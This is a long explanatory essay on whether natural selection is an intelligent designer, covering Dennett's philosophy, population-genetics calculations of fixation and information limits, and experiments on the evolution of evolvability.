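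In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) argues that evolution and engineers differ only in degree. He imagines an ideal system that responds appropriately to any new circumstance, and does so because the response is appropriate. No such system exists, he says, any more than a frictionless bearing does. Selection falls short because it only filters. It can spread a useful variation that turns up, but nothing guarantees that one will. Engineers fall short too. Some are "doltish and habit-bound" and will adopt a good solution if it happens to occur to them, while others have brilliant insight into the reasons for and against a design. Dennett asks how sensitive to reasons a system must be to count as really responding to them, and he sees no principled cutoff.

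He is probably right about the line, but a difference in degree can still be very large. An engineer who has run out of ideas can notice this, ask a colleague, or work out what a solution would have to look like, whereas a population that lacks a useful mutation has no way of detecting this.

### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett also thinks there can be reasons for a design even if nobody has ever thought of them. Some ground-nesting birds flutter away from a fox as if they had a broken wing, so that the fox follows them and misses the chicks. The bird doesn't have to know the reason for this behavior, and Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. The blog New Savanna (2015) quotes a passage in which he asks who recognized the rationale behind a bird's design, and answers "nobody." The philosopher Joseph Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, explains that on Dennett's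 account, organisms have reasons for their behavior that they cannot represent to themselves.

Another post on New Savanna (2015) describes the distinction behind this idea. A "how come?" explanation describes how something came about without giving it a purpose, while a "what for?" explanation gives its purpose. Dennett holds that the lifeless Earth had plenty of causes but no purposes, and that natural selection produced the first things with a purpose.

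The blogger objects that free-floating rationales are redundant, because once we know which birds left more young, and how, adding a reason doesn't help us predict anything else. But thinking about reasons has helped researchers make discoveries. *Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (2005), also by Tooby and Cosmides, describes a search for the mechanism by which people recognize their siblings. Children of close relatives have more genetic diseases, so selection should have favored some way of avoiding incest. Nobody can see relatedness directly, so the mechanism would have to use clues that were available to hunter-gatherers. Two likely clues were seeing one's mother care for a baby and living with another child for years.

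The researchers predicted that both clues would increase sexual aversion and willingness to help, and their studies supported this. Older siblings relied on different clues from younger ones. What people consciously believed about who was their sibling did not predict their aversion, once the researchers controlled for how long the two had lived together. The researchers had therefore found the mechanism by thinking of a good reason for it, although the people who had it were not acting on that reason.

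The blogger could reply that the prediction came from facts about past selection, and that "reason" is only a short name for those facts. That seems fair, but a short name that helps researchers decide where to look is useful. Its usefulness doesn't refute the premise that selection has no reasons of its own, because the researchers, not selection, worked out the reason.

### The intentional stance

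Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Habits*, a paper on personhood, describes the steps. One first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose. Finally, one predicts that it will do whatever furthers those goals in light of those beliefs. The method works for dogs and chess computers as well as for people. Someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to protect its king can predict many of its moves without seeing the program.

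*Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* quotes a passage in which Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon," but one that we can detect only by adopting the intentional stance. The paper points out that this account could become circular. Dennett cannot explain what it is to adopt the stance by appealing to the adopter's own beliefs and desires, because the stance is supposed to explain what beliefs and desires are.

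The stance predicts some of what evolution does. If we treat bacteria as wanting to survive, we correctly expect them to become resistant when a doctor gives three antibiotics one after another. But the stance can also mislead us, because a rational agent that wanted eyes would accept the burden of a useless first part, and no population on the imaginary eyeless planet ever does.

Dennett gives an example of how little the stance may guarantee. The philosopher Jon Ringen had written that optimality principles predict that snails will evolve the best trait for responding to a parasite that castrates them. Dennett replied that either they will or they won't. If they don't, the parasites may wipe out the snails and thereby themselves, or the two species may settle into a fairly stable cycle. A chess player facing a computer would soon give up on the stance if its only prediction was that the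 computer would either find the best move or not. The stance works for evolution mainly when useful variants already exist or can be reached in a few small steps.

### Can evolution be wrong?

The philosopher Fred Adams sets a stricter standard. He disagrees with researchers who find cognition in cells and plants, arguing that a cognitive system needs representations that can misrepresent and whose content doesn't depend on how somebody else interprets them.

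*Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* describes a standard test case from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Certain marine bacteria can survive only where there is no oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere direct them toward magnetic north and so down to oxygen-free water. In the southern hemisphere, they head for magnetic south. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the north, its magnets lead it the wrong way and it dies. Philosophers have suggested both that the magnets represent oxygen-free water, in which case they misrepresented where it was, and that they represent only a magnetic direction, in which case they were accurate even though the bacterium died.

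Dennett doubts that such cases have a hidden right answer. He gives the example of a vending machine part that detects counterfeit coins, where whether it was an error to reject a particular coin depends on what the people who use the machine want from it.

Evolution is harder to call mistaken than the vending machine, because it has no users. Suppose sand blows over the lava where the dark mice live, and owls begin to catch them. We could say the mice's genes were wrong about the color of the ground, or we could just as well say the genes still accurately reflect which mice reproduced in the past. A harmful mutation isn't a mistaken judgment either, because nothing judged that it would help.

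By Adams's standard, evolution has a weaker claim to cognition than the bacterium, because selection gave the bacterium's magnets a function that they can fail to perform, but nothing gave selection a function. The standard also excludes the amoebas and flatworms that Chis-Ciure and Levin scored highly for search efficiency, unless someone can show that these organisms represent things in the required sense.

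Having beliefs that can be wrong is useful to a designer because she can correct them. An instrument maker who discovers that she used the wrong refractive index for water can correct every lens she planned with it before grinding any of them. A fish population has no such figure to correct, so selection can act only on the lenses that fish actually grow.

### Researchers who call evolution intelligent

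Some researchers think the argument starts from the wrong definition. *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (World Economic Forum, 2016) notes that people usually describe evolution as "unintelligent." The article rejects supernatural explanations but reports computer models that connect evolution with learning and intelligent problem solving. If populations can learn from past selection which kinds of variation tend to help, the premise that selection has no foresight at least needs qualifying.

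Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019), in *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, go further and count evolution as an intelligent system. They blame slow progress toward general artificial intelligence on anthropocentric bias, and want a theory that covers people, machines and anything else that behaves intelligently. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, looks to evolutionary biology for better ways to build AI and treats the view that evolution is intelligent as plausible.

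The charge of human bias is reasonable against anyone who says an intelligent designer must have a brain or speak. It is weaker against requiring foresight, because any designer with enough foresight, whatever it was made of, could put up with the useless early stages of an eye to get a working one. A theory of intelligence broad enough to include evolution would still have to distinguish designers that can do this from those that can't.

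### What a designer without understanding can find

Tooby and Cosmides think highly of evolution as a designer. "As engineers go, natural selection is superlative," they write in *Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, citing the eye, the liver and the immune system. Some of their comparisons are out of date. In 2000 they argued that no artificial system came close to human language, but AI systems now converse fluently. They have also remarked that evolution's lack of intelligence "cuts both ways." An engineer considers only designs she can imagine, whereas random mutations have no such limit, so selection can arrive at solutions nobody would have thought of. In a small example from Orgel's experiment, RNA came to copy itself best in the presence of a compound that had once stopped it from copying.

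Engineers sometimes deliberately set aside their own knowledge for this reason. Astronomy (2015) describes a team that needed a truss, a framework of struts, that would hardly vibrate, since even slight vibrations can cripple an astronomical satellite. The team started with a traditional design and gave it to a computer program with no engineering principles built in. The program could only combine existing trusses, change them at random, and compare the results by a standard the team had set.

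The advantage has limits, since every intermediate form still has to survive. Evolution can probably reach some designs that no engineer would imagine, but there are probably others it cannot reach even though an engineer can imagine them.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

Two people can agree on everything biologists know about pocket mice and still disagree about whether to call natural selection intelligent. If they also expect the same thing to happen on the next lava flow, they disagree only about how to use the word. Such disagreements arise partly because "intelligent" has several senses. Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. A bat's sonar has only the first kind, so people who disagree about whether to call it intelligent may be using different senses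 of the word.

The same suspicion arises in the debate about cells and plants. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, reports the complaint that people who call plants, slime molds and bacteria "cognitive" are misapplying the term or changing the subject. Evolving Thoughts' *do bacteria think* suggests that describing ants in the language of baseball is harmless, but that using the rules of baseball to infer what the ants will do next is a mistake.

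Someone who calls evolution intelligent might expect mutations for dark fur to arise more often in mice because they have moved to dark rock. Geneticists can test this claim, and the evidence is against it. Calling evolution unintelligent can lead to similar errors, such as concluding that an organ must be badly designed because nobody planned it.

Calling evolution a learner could also reflect a real discovery. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* contrasts philosophers who first define cognition and then see what qualifies with biologists who start from what organisms do and look for shared capacities and mechanisms. Skeptics reply that nobody has shown that "learning" or "memory" in organisms without neurons is even remotely like what psychologists study. Evidence could settle part of that disagreement, and part of the one about evolution. If theories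 of learning could predict which variations a population will produce, and simpler accounts of selection could not, biologists would have a good empirical reason to call evolution a learner, though this would not show that evolution understands what it makes.

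## How fast can natural selection build something complex?

People can calculate how fast natural selection works without first agreeing on what intelligence is, and Yudkowsky's case for calling evolution stupid relies on such calculations. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he considers a mutation with a fitness advantage of 3 percent, which is large for a single mutation. He then gives the chance that it reaches fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it, and the time this takes:

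probability of fixation = 2s

generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

Here s is the advantage (0.03) and N is the population size. In a population of 100,000, the mutation has a 6 percent chance of spreading, which would take about 768 generations.

### One gene

The first formula goes back to a 1927 paper by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. A new mutation starts as a single copy, which can easily disappear through bad luck. Suppose each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, 1.03 on average. About 36 percent of the time it leaves none. More generally, a line of copies dies out only if the lines of all its descendants die out. If π is the probability that the line survives, then

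1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π).

When a mutation's advantage, s, is small, its chance of spreading through the population is about 2s. For a 3 percent advantage, the full equation gives 5.8 percent. The approximation fails for large advantages, since 2s is more than 100 percent when s is above 50 percent. Population size doesn't matter. Once there are a hundred copies of a mutation with a 3 percent advantage, the chance of losing them all is about 0.3 percent, however many other animals there are. The formula assumes that the population isn't shrinking and that one copy of the gene is enough to have an effect.

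The second formula follows from an equation that *Natural selection and gene substitution* defends for growing, shrinking and stable populations alike:

dp/dt = s p(1 − p),

where p is the proportion of the population with the new variant. The variant spreads slowly while it is rare, and slowly again when nearly everyone has it. It takes 384 generations to get from one copy to half the population and another 384 to get from there to all but one. Only 306 of the 768 generations are spent between 1 percent and 99 percent. Larger populations don't take much longer, and one of 500,000 needs 875 generations.

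The wait for a mutation that succeeds can be longer than the time it then takes to spread. Yudkowsky estimates that in a population of a million, a particular copying error turns up about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of spreading, it takes about 17 occurrences, or 1,700 generations, before one succeeds. Spreading then takes another 920 generations.

Yudkowsky compares the spread of a beneficial gene to a Henry Ford who has no investors and no imitators. Ford has to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 more cars, and repeat this until he has a million. A reader suggested that animals speed things up by choosing healthy mates. Another replied that even a breeding program can give the best animals only so many offspring. But s measures a gene's advantage in offspring, which can be much larger than its effect on performance. If owls catch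 the slowest mouse, a mouse that runs 1 percent faster than its neighbors may leave far more than 1 percent more young. A gene with a 30 percent advantage spreads roughly ten times as fast as one with a 3 percent advantage.

### Parts that depend on each other

Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent. Once every animal has A, B's chance is 10 percent, a hundred times higher. B therefore usually spreads only after A has become common, and any later gene that depends on B spreads only after B has.

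With the figures for a population of a million, each part takes about 2,600 generations, including the wait for the mutation. A hundred parts evolved one after another would take 260,000 generations, or about 5 million years if a generation lasts 20 years. This agrees with Yudkowsky's estimate of several million years for a complex adaptation. His programmer can make the same number of parts in an afternoon, because she can make one part with a later one in mind, change several together, and locate a fault with a single test.

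The estimate for evolution is somewhat too high because the stages can overlap. A reader asked whether fixation means that every member of the population has the gene. Yudkowsky said that it does in the equations, and that this matters for something like an eye, which probably needs at least 100 genes. If each gene were independently present in 99 percent of animals, only 37 percent would have all 100. But he conceded that selection would already favor B considerably once half the population had A. He didn't know how long that would take. By the equation above, it takes half the time needed for fixation, so starting each gene when the previous one is halfway there would nearly halve the time spent spreading, but the programmer would still be much faster.

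### Many genes at once

When improvements don't depend on each other, a population can work on many of them at once. *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* gives the rate at which favorable mutations accumulate as the population size, times the rate of beneficial mutations per individual, times the average chance of fixation. Suppose that in a population of 100,000, one newborn per generation has a new mutation with a 3 percent advantage. (The mutation rate is invented.) Each mutation has a 6 percent chance of fixation, so one succeeds about every 17 generations. A successful mutation takes 768 generations to spread, but about 46 are spreading at any time, much as a car factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build.

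Natural selection combines good mutations far more effectively in species that reproduce sexually. If two good mutations arise in different bacteria that never exchange genes, their descendants compete, and when one line takes over, the other line's mutation is lost. In sexual animals, one grandchild can inherit both. Mutations still interfere with each other somewhat, because each one that spreads lowers the chances of others carried by animals that lack it.

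Populations often don't have to wait for new mutations. Breeders can change almost any trait in almost any population steadily for hundreds of generations, provided the population is large enough (Barton 2022, *The “New Synthesis”*). Most of the change comes from variants already present at the start, which sex reshuffles into new combinations. Barton simulated 10,000 individuals with 1,000 genes affecting one trait, then moved the trait's best value far from the population's average. The average reached the new best value within 50 generations. The genes took thousands of generations to settle, and only seven variants with large effects ever spread to the whole population, accounting for a little over a third of the change.

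A biologist who timed how long those seven genes took to become fixed would have concluded that the population adapted very slowly, although it had finished adapting long before then. The simulation treated the trait as a simple sum of the genes' effects, which is a reasonable model of height but a poor one of an eye. The result shows how quickly selection can adjust something that already exists.

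Genes can also cross between species. Some of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that viruses carry them across, and that some species have turned out to be hybrids. This probably makes little difference to mammals, but it matters a lot to bacteria, since the genes available in the wider population can far outnumber those in any one cell. If a bacterium picks up a working resistance gene from another species, its lineage doesn't have to evolve one itself.

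### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 Haldane gave a reason to doubt that a population can replace many genes at once. For a new variant to take over, carriers of the old one have to die early or leave fewer offspring. In the simplest case, this removes a share s(1 − p) of the population in each generation. Adding up these losses over the whole spread gives

total cost = ln(1/p₀),

measured in multiples of the population size, where p₀ is the variant's starting proportion. The advantage s has dropped out. Strong selection removes more animals per generation, but for fewer generations. For a single copy in a population of 100,000, the cost is 11.5 times the population, or 1.15 million animals that die or fail to reproduce.

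Haldane thought that for natural selection to replace one gene, it typically has to cause deaths totaling about 30 times the population. If a species can lose a tenth of its members to this selection in each generation, it can replace one gene every 300 generations. An animal with 20-year generations would replace only about 170 genes in a million years.

Felsenstein later argued that Haldane's cost of selection comes from changes in the environment, not from improvement itself. When lava covers pale ground, pale mice start dying faster than before. If too many die before dark fur spreads, the population goes extinct rather than just evolving more slowly. A useful mutation that appears in an unchanged environment causes no such extra deaths, and it leaves the population better able to withstand the next change. A single death can also count toward several replacements if the animal that dies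 has the worse variant of many genes. Haldane's 300 generations is a reasonable estimate for a species that struggles to keep up with its surroundings one gene at a time, but it isn't a general speed limit.

### One bit per generation

R. P. Worden proposed a limit, in bits per generation, on how fast selection can add genetic information in 1995, and Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, only two of the children can replace them, so selection picks one in eight, which is 3 bits. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at about 1 bit per generation. This is the total for all the genes under selection in the whole population.

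He then calculated how much genetic information a mammal could keep. Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation. If removing each harmful error takes one death, and a species can sustain only about one such death per birth, selection can protect at most 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per letter.

Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it didn't give the expected result. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information a sexual population could keep grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. For mammals that would be something like 10¹⁶ letters, while the human genome has only 3 billion. Yudkowsky added a note to the post withdrawing the 25-megabyte figure and asking people not to cite his calculation, but he kept the general idea of a limit. He still thought about one bit per generation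 fitted the observed pace of evolution, and saw no reason to think dogs were more complex than dinosaurs.

The calculation failed because one death can remove many harmful mutations. If the average animal has 10,000 slightly harmful mutations and sexual reproduction distributes them at random, some animals get about 100 more than average and others about 100 fewer. If the half with the most mutations doesn't reproduce, the average falls by about 80. Selection in the simulation could therefore offset about 80 new mutations per animal in each generation instead of one.

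### How much sex adds

The physicist David MacKay (2002) modelled how sex affects the speed of evolution. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good positions. A child inherits each position from either parent with equal probability. On average, children are as fit as their parents, but some are fitter and some less fit. Mutation also produces variety, but it lowers the average fitness of well-adapted animals' children, because most mutations in such animals are harmful.

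If the fitter half of the children survive, the average number of good positions rises in each generation by about

0.62 × √(f(1 − f)G),

where f is the proportion of positions that are already good. With 10,000 positions, half of them good, this is 31 positions per generation. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one. The sexual population would go from half right to perfect in about 250 generations if the good positions stayed randomly distributed the whole time, an assumption that MacKay himself calls reckless.

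Half of all positions would be good by chance, so each good position is worth less than one bit of optimization power. In the model, going from 5,000 good positions to 6,000 takes about 32 generations. Only about one random genome in 2²⁹⁰ has that many, so the gain is 290 bits, or about 9 per generation. Even by this count, the model gains well over one bit per generation.

*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a critical essay on both calculations, finds MacKay more convincing than Worden. Worden had concluded that humans could not have had time to evolve a special mechanism for learning language, but the essay argues that his limit applies only to asexual organisms and to traits that don't affect eggs or sperm. It also objects that MacKay assumes random mating, when choosy mating could make evolution even faster. But MacKay mentions that a sexual population smaller than about √G becomes inbred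 and loses its advantage.

### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers both sexual and asexual populations. They measure information by how much selection changes the likely outcome. Suppose we could rerun evolution many times, and that without selection a certain gene variant would win in half the runs. If selection raises this to 90 percent, it has added 0.53 bits, and if it raises it to 100 percent, it has added 1 bit. In general,

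D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ),

where ψ is the probability of each outcome with selection and φ is its probability without. The limit is then

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

C, the cost of selection, measures how unequally members of the population reproduce. If half the population has all the offspring, C is 1 bit. The factor k is 1 for asexual populations and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. Earlier limits, such as Worden's, were roughly C. For a population of 10,000 sexually reproducing animals, the new limit is 20,000 times higher.

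A population gets close to this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Under the strongest possible selection, only the carrier of a new mutation reproduces. The mutation spreads to the whole population in one generation, but each unit of cost adds only one bit, because most of the cost goes into speeding up the spread, which doesn't change the final outcome. When selection only slightly favors each of many variants, a unit of cost can add as many as N bits. Selection is weak in this sense when N × s is below about 1. For Yudkowsky's gene, N × s is 3,000, so his standard example is one of the least efficient ways for selection to add information.

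Hledík and colleagues calculate that the ancestors of humans could in principle have gained 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity, in about a million generations. That is 600 bits per generation, in a population of 10,000 with modest differences in reproduction. They think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

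Their results for maintaining information also explain the error in Yudkowsky's figure of 25 megabytes. With strong selection and a mammal's mutation rate, a population can maintain about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes, per unit of cost, which is fairly close to his figure. With weak selection, a population of 10,000 can maintain about a trillion bits at the same cost, far more than the human genome could hold. In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. Each gene contributed less than a tenth of a bit, equivalent to having the better variant about 67 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

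According to Barton, the maximum rate of gain is proportional to a population's effective size if it reproduces sexually, but only to the logarithm of that size if it reproduces asexually. If the effective size grows from a thousand to a million, the maximum rises a thousandfold with sex but only doubles without it. With sex, each birth or death can provide separate evidence about which genes are useful.

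### When genes interact

MacKay's formula depends on each position being good or bad by itself, but real genes interact. He tested the effect of interactions by making fitness depend on pairs of positions, where a pair counted toward fitness only if its two members differed. At first the sexual population did worse than the asexual one, because shuffling split up good pairs. It eventually overtook the asexual population because it was better at removing harmful mutations. Both populations improved more slowly than they had without interactions.

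Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe how bad things can get. They use a standard model that starts from a random genome, adds one beneficial mutation at a time, and stops at a local optimum. For a bacterium with 5 million DNA letters and no interactions, evolution changes about three quarters of the letters and reaches the best possible genome. If every letter affects the value of every other letter, the expected number of changes is only

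ln(3L − 1),

where L is the number of letters. For 5 million letters this is about 17. Evolution stops after changing one letter in 300,000, and the rest of the genome is as random as it was at the start.

No living thing could have evolved under interactions that extreme, and, as Felsenstein and English argued, physical effects tend to be more local. But the model also undermines a common way of measuring what evolution has achieved. Biologists often count the letters that selection protects from change, at 2 bits each. In the stalled bacterium, selection protects every letter, so this method gives 10 million bits for a sequence that selection has hardly changed. Peck and Waxman therefore propose measuring how much more accurately we could predict an organism's characteristics by taking natural selection into account, given the fitness of each possible type.

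The usual count gives at least 49 megabytes of information for the human genome, about twice Yudkowsky's withdrawn limit, though by Peck and Waxman's argument the true figure could be much lower. Spread over 3.5 billion years at one generation per year, even 49 megabytes comes to only about a tenth of a bit per generation, and the average is lower still because most of our ancestors were microbes that reproduced far more often than once a year. Yudkowsky was probably right that the average net gain has been small. But he was wrong to treat that average as the fastest rate selection can achieve, since a lineage may gain information quickly for a while and then spend a very long time replacing or merely keeping it.

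### Timing one nerve cell

One reader of *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* objected to measuring evolution by the spread of a single gene. He compared this to measuring a nervous system by the abilities of a dendrite, a branch through which a nerve cell receives signals. Nerve cells are slow compared with transistors, but nobody concludes that brains are stupid, because billions of cells work together. Yudkowsky replied that his figures were averages, and that it would be very surprising to see a gene spread ten times faster. This is a good defense of the 768-generation figure, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about what many genes can do together.

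The objection works for changes that can happen at the same time. Barton's population reached its new optimum within 50 generations, which no calculation about a single gene would have predicted. The objection works less well for the programmer's hundred parts, because they depend on each other. If one part is useful only after another has become common, the spread of 46 unrelated genes in the meantime doesn't help. Brains also have to do some things in order, but a nerve cell can respond within milliseconds, and an afternoon has more than 10 million of them. A population gets only one round of selection per generation.

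## Can evolution become better at searching?

Each round of selection would achieve more if it had better variants to act on. Biologists call a population's capacity to produce useful heritable variation its evolvability. Some researchers think natural selection can increase evolvability by a process equivalent to learning.

### Learning through the links between genes

Learning theory explains how a series of small adjustments, each guided by reward or penalty, can store past experience and direct later behavior toward good outcomes. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argue that natural selection does the same when it acts on the links between genes.

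Genes regulate one another, so a mutation in one gene may alter several traits at once. The links between genes determine which traits change together, and these links mutate too. In his article for the World Economic Forum, Watson gives the example of limb length. Suppose taller animals would do better. If forelimbs and hindlimbs vary independently, a mutation that lengthens only the forelimbs may leave the animal worse off. If the same gene affects all four limbs, one mutation makes the whole animal taller. Past selection has shaped these links, so it affects whether evolution can reach extra height in one small step or gets stuck at a local optimum.

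Training changes an artificial neural network in a similar way. The network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training strengthens the connections that helped produce good answers. A mutation that strengthens the link between two genes tends to spread through a population if the traits it ties together are useful together. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, a review article, calls the result a "logbook for prior selection". It cites laboratory experiments in which researchers induced several species of *Pheidole* ants to produce an unusual "supersoldier" caste. The ants had apparently retained the ability to develop this caste for 45 to 60 million years without using it.

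The ants are an example of memory, because an old design came back. To become better at searching, evolution would also have to produce useful designs that selection had never tested.

### A simulation of new environments

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated this with imaginary insects in *How evolution learns to generalise*. Each insect has 16 traits in four groups of four, and each group controls a body part, such as the forewings. Only two of a group's 16 possible settings are ever useful, roughly a proper pair of wings or none, so 16 of the 65,536 possible insects have a useful setting for every part. (The paper also gives the number of possible insects as 2¹², which doesn't fit four groups of four.) The researchers treated half of the 16 useful insects as mirror images of the rest, leaving eight ideal insects, each suited to a different environment.

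An insect's genes set the starting values of its traits in the embryo. They also set the links, which determine how strongly each trait influences the others as the embryo develops. The adult's fitness is

fitness = ½(1 + P·S/N) − λc,

where P is the adult insect, S is the current ideal, and N is the number of traits. P·S/N runs from −1, when every trait is wrong, to 1, when every trait is right. The last term is the cost of maintaining the links, c, multiplied by a weight, λ. The simulation kept a mutation only if it raised fitness in the current environment. The environment switched back and forth between just three of the eight ideals.

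The researchers then let embryos develop from random starting values to see what the evolved links produced. When the environment had switched every two generations, the embryos all developed into one compromise insect that matched none of the three ideals. When it had switched every 4 million generations, they developed only into the first ideal. When it had switched every 40,000 generations, they developed into all three past ideals and, less often, into three insects from the same set of eight that had never been favored by selection. No rate of switching produced all eight.

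Machine-learning researchers would call this overfitting, in which a system memorizes its training examples and gets worse at handling new ones. In another run without a penalty for links, the insects' fit to the three past environments kept improving, while their fit to the whole set first improved and then declined. Programmers often reduce overfitting by penalizing connections. When Kouvaris and colleagues added a penalty that favored fewer links, the embryos developed into all eight ideals, five of which selection had never favored. Random noise in the environment and a penalty that favored weaker links each helped a little, but neither produced all eight. If the penalty for links was too high, the population learned nothing.

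With few links, the variety of insects that developed from random embryos fell from 16 bits to 4, so a particular useful insect turned up about once in 16 tries instead of once in 65,536. Dembski and Marks would call the 12 bits saved active information and ask where they came from. In the simulation, they came from earlier selection and from a penalty on links that happened to suit environments built from separate, reusable parts. After this learning, an environment that required half a wing would be harder to adapt to than it was at the start, because the embryos hardly ever develop one.

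### An experiment with bacteria

Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), tested whether selection can bias mutations toward useful outcomes in living bacteria. They used two forms of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One makes a lot of cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of broth in a still tube. The mat creates conditions that favor the other form, which makes no cellulose and colonizes the mat. That form uses up the oxygen in the broth, which favors mat-formers again.

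The researchers started each tube with bacteria of one form. After three or six days, depending on the direction of the switch, they spread a sample on a plate and looked for a colony of the other form. If they found one, they used it to start the next tube. If not, that lineage was extinct, and they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The experiment had four groups of eight lineages and took three years.

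One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, mutations disabled DNA repair and raised the mutation rate across the whole genome at least 300-fold. In the fourth group, the general mutation rate stayed the same, but one gene began to mutate extremely often, and these mutations switched the bacteria between the two forms.

This gene, *pflu0185*, normally keeps cellulose production down. It contains the seven letters GGTGCCC, followed by another GGTG. When a cell copies its DNA, the strands sometimes slip between the two similar stretches, and the new DNA has the seven letters twice. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and seven is not a multiple of three, so the cell misreads the rest of the gene and starts making cellulose. If the strands slip again and lose the extra copy, the gene works again. Gaining two more copies also repairs it, because the three extra copies add 21 letters,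 which is a multiple of three. Each extra copy makes further slipping more likely. With five extra copies, the gene had this kind of mutation more than 10,000 times as often as in the original bacteria.

Getting there took a long series of mutations. At first the switches involved 84 different genes. Then *pflu0185* went through 24 mutations that alternately turned its function off and on. Some of the mutations that turned it back on made the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as before, which also made slipping more likely. Each mutation spread because it produced the form of cell that did best in the tube at the time. Cells that inherited the first seven-letter duplication were then about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that inherited other mutations. As these duplications became the usual way to switch, the share of lineages that went extinct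 at each switch fell from 26 percent to 10 percent.

The researchers next ran a harder test on bacteria with one extra copy. They started 32 lineages in populations a thirtieth of the previous size and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those failed the second. The lineages that lasted had gained copies instead. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

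Fast switching also left more time for other improvements. When a change in the number of copies stopped cells from making cellulose, 21 percent of the switches came with additional mutations, compared with 6 percent of other switches. In one lineage, two such mutations together raised the fitness of mat-forming cells by about 40 percent.

The Max Planck Society titled its announcement of the experiment *Adaptation with foresight* (2025). Paul Rainey, one of the experimenters, was more careful in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025), describing mechanisms that "seem to confer evolutionary foresight." The gene cannot detect which form will do best next. It gains and loses copies in every tube, and selection keeps the cells that happened to change in the right direction. But concentrating mutations where they have repeatedly been useful is still a far better way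 to search than scattering them over millions of letters of DNA.

### Adaptation or by-product?

Natural selection favors variants that help now, so it may not improve evolvability. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, acknowledge that evolved links between genes could hinder later adaptation as easily as help it, and that biologists disagree about whether evolvability can improve systematically. If it improves only by luck, an evolvable population is like a searcher who happened to start in a good place.

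In the bacteria, evolvability was an adaptation. Lineages that could not switch died out, and lineages that could switch replaced them, so selection acted on the ability to evolve as well as on the cells. But the researchers imposed this process themselves, and without replacements all four groups would have died out early. They call their procedure contrived and think such strict conditions are probably uncommon in nature. The most likely natural cases are disease-causing bacteria, which have to keep changing to survive their hosts' immune responses. Many of them have similar mutation-prone repeats in the genes that affect how they interact with their environment.

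Lineages did not compete in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation. The insects lost links because links reduced their fitness, and having fewer links also made them better able to adapt. Evolvability was therefore a by-product, much as an engineer who simplifies a machine to save money may later find it easier to modify. The search still improved, but such an improvement may not last if links become less harmful to fitness.

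Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reports a case from a long-running experiment with *E. coli* in which the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. This shows that evolvability can decide which strain wins, but the winners may have owed their potential to luck in which mutations they got first, rather than to earlier selection for it.

### When the future is different

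Past selection helps only if later environments resemble earlier ones. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2025), a study of simulated organisms, changing environments led to higher mutation rates and to genomes in which mutations were more often useful. The improved genomes helped the organisms adapt quickly to environments their ancestors had already met. In wholly new environments, the higher mutation rates helped instead, and these bring the population closer to blind search. Engineers also depend on the future resembling the past, but they can often work out the effects of a difference before they build anything.

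According to the University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016), Watson thinks evolution can anticipate future needs as learning systems do. But he agrees that evolution doesn't explicitly think ahead, so this kind of learning falls short of the foresight that some people require of an intelligent designer. It could still help the population on the imaginary eyeless planet, which would otherwise stay blind. If earlier selection for some other organ had linked the genes for all three parts of an eye, one mutation might produce the three together, and eyes could evolve.

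### Valiant's limits

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which mechanisms evolution could acquire in a reasonable time. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, uses "evolvable" to describe sets of possible mechanisms, not populations. His typical mechanism is a circuit in a cell that decides whether to make a protein, depending on which of n other proteins are present. For each combination x of those proteins there is a best response, f(x), which is +1 for making the protein and −1 for not making it. A circuit that responds with r(x) has the performance

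Perf = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x),

where D(x) is how often combination x occurs. A circuit that is always right scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

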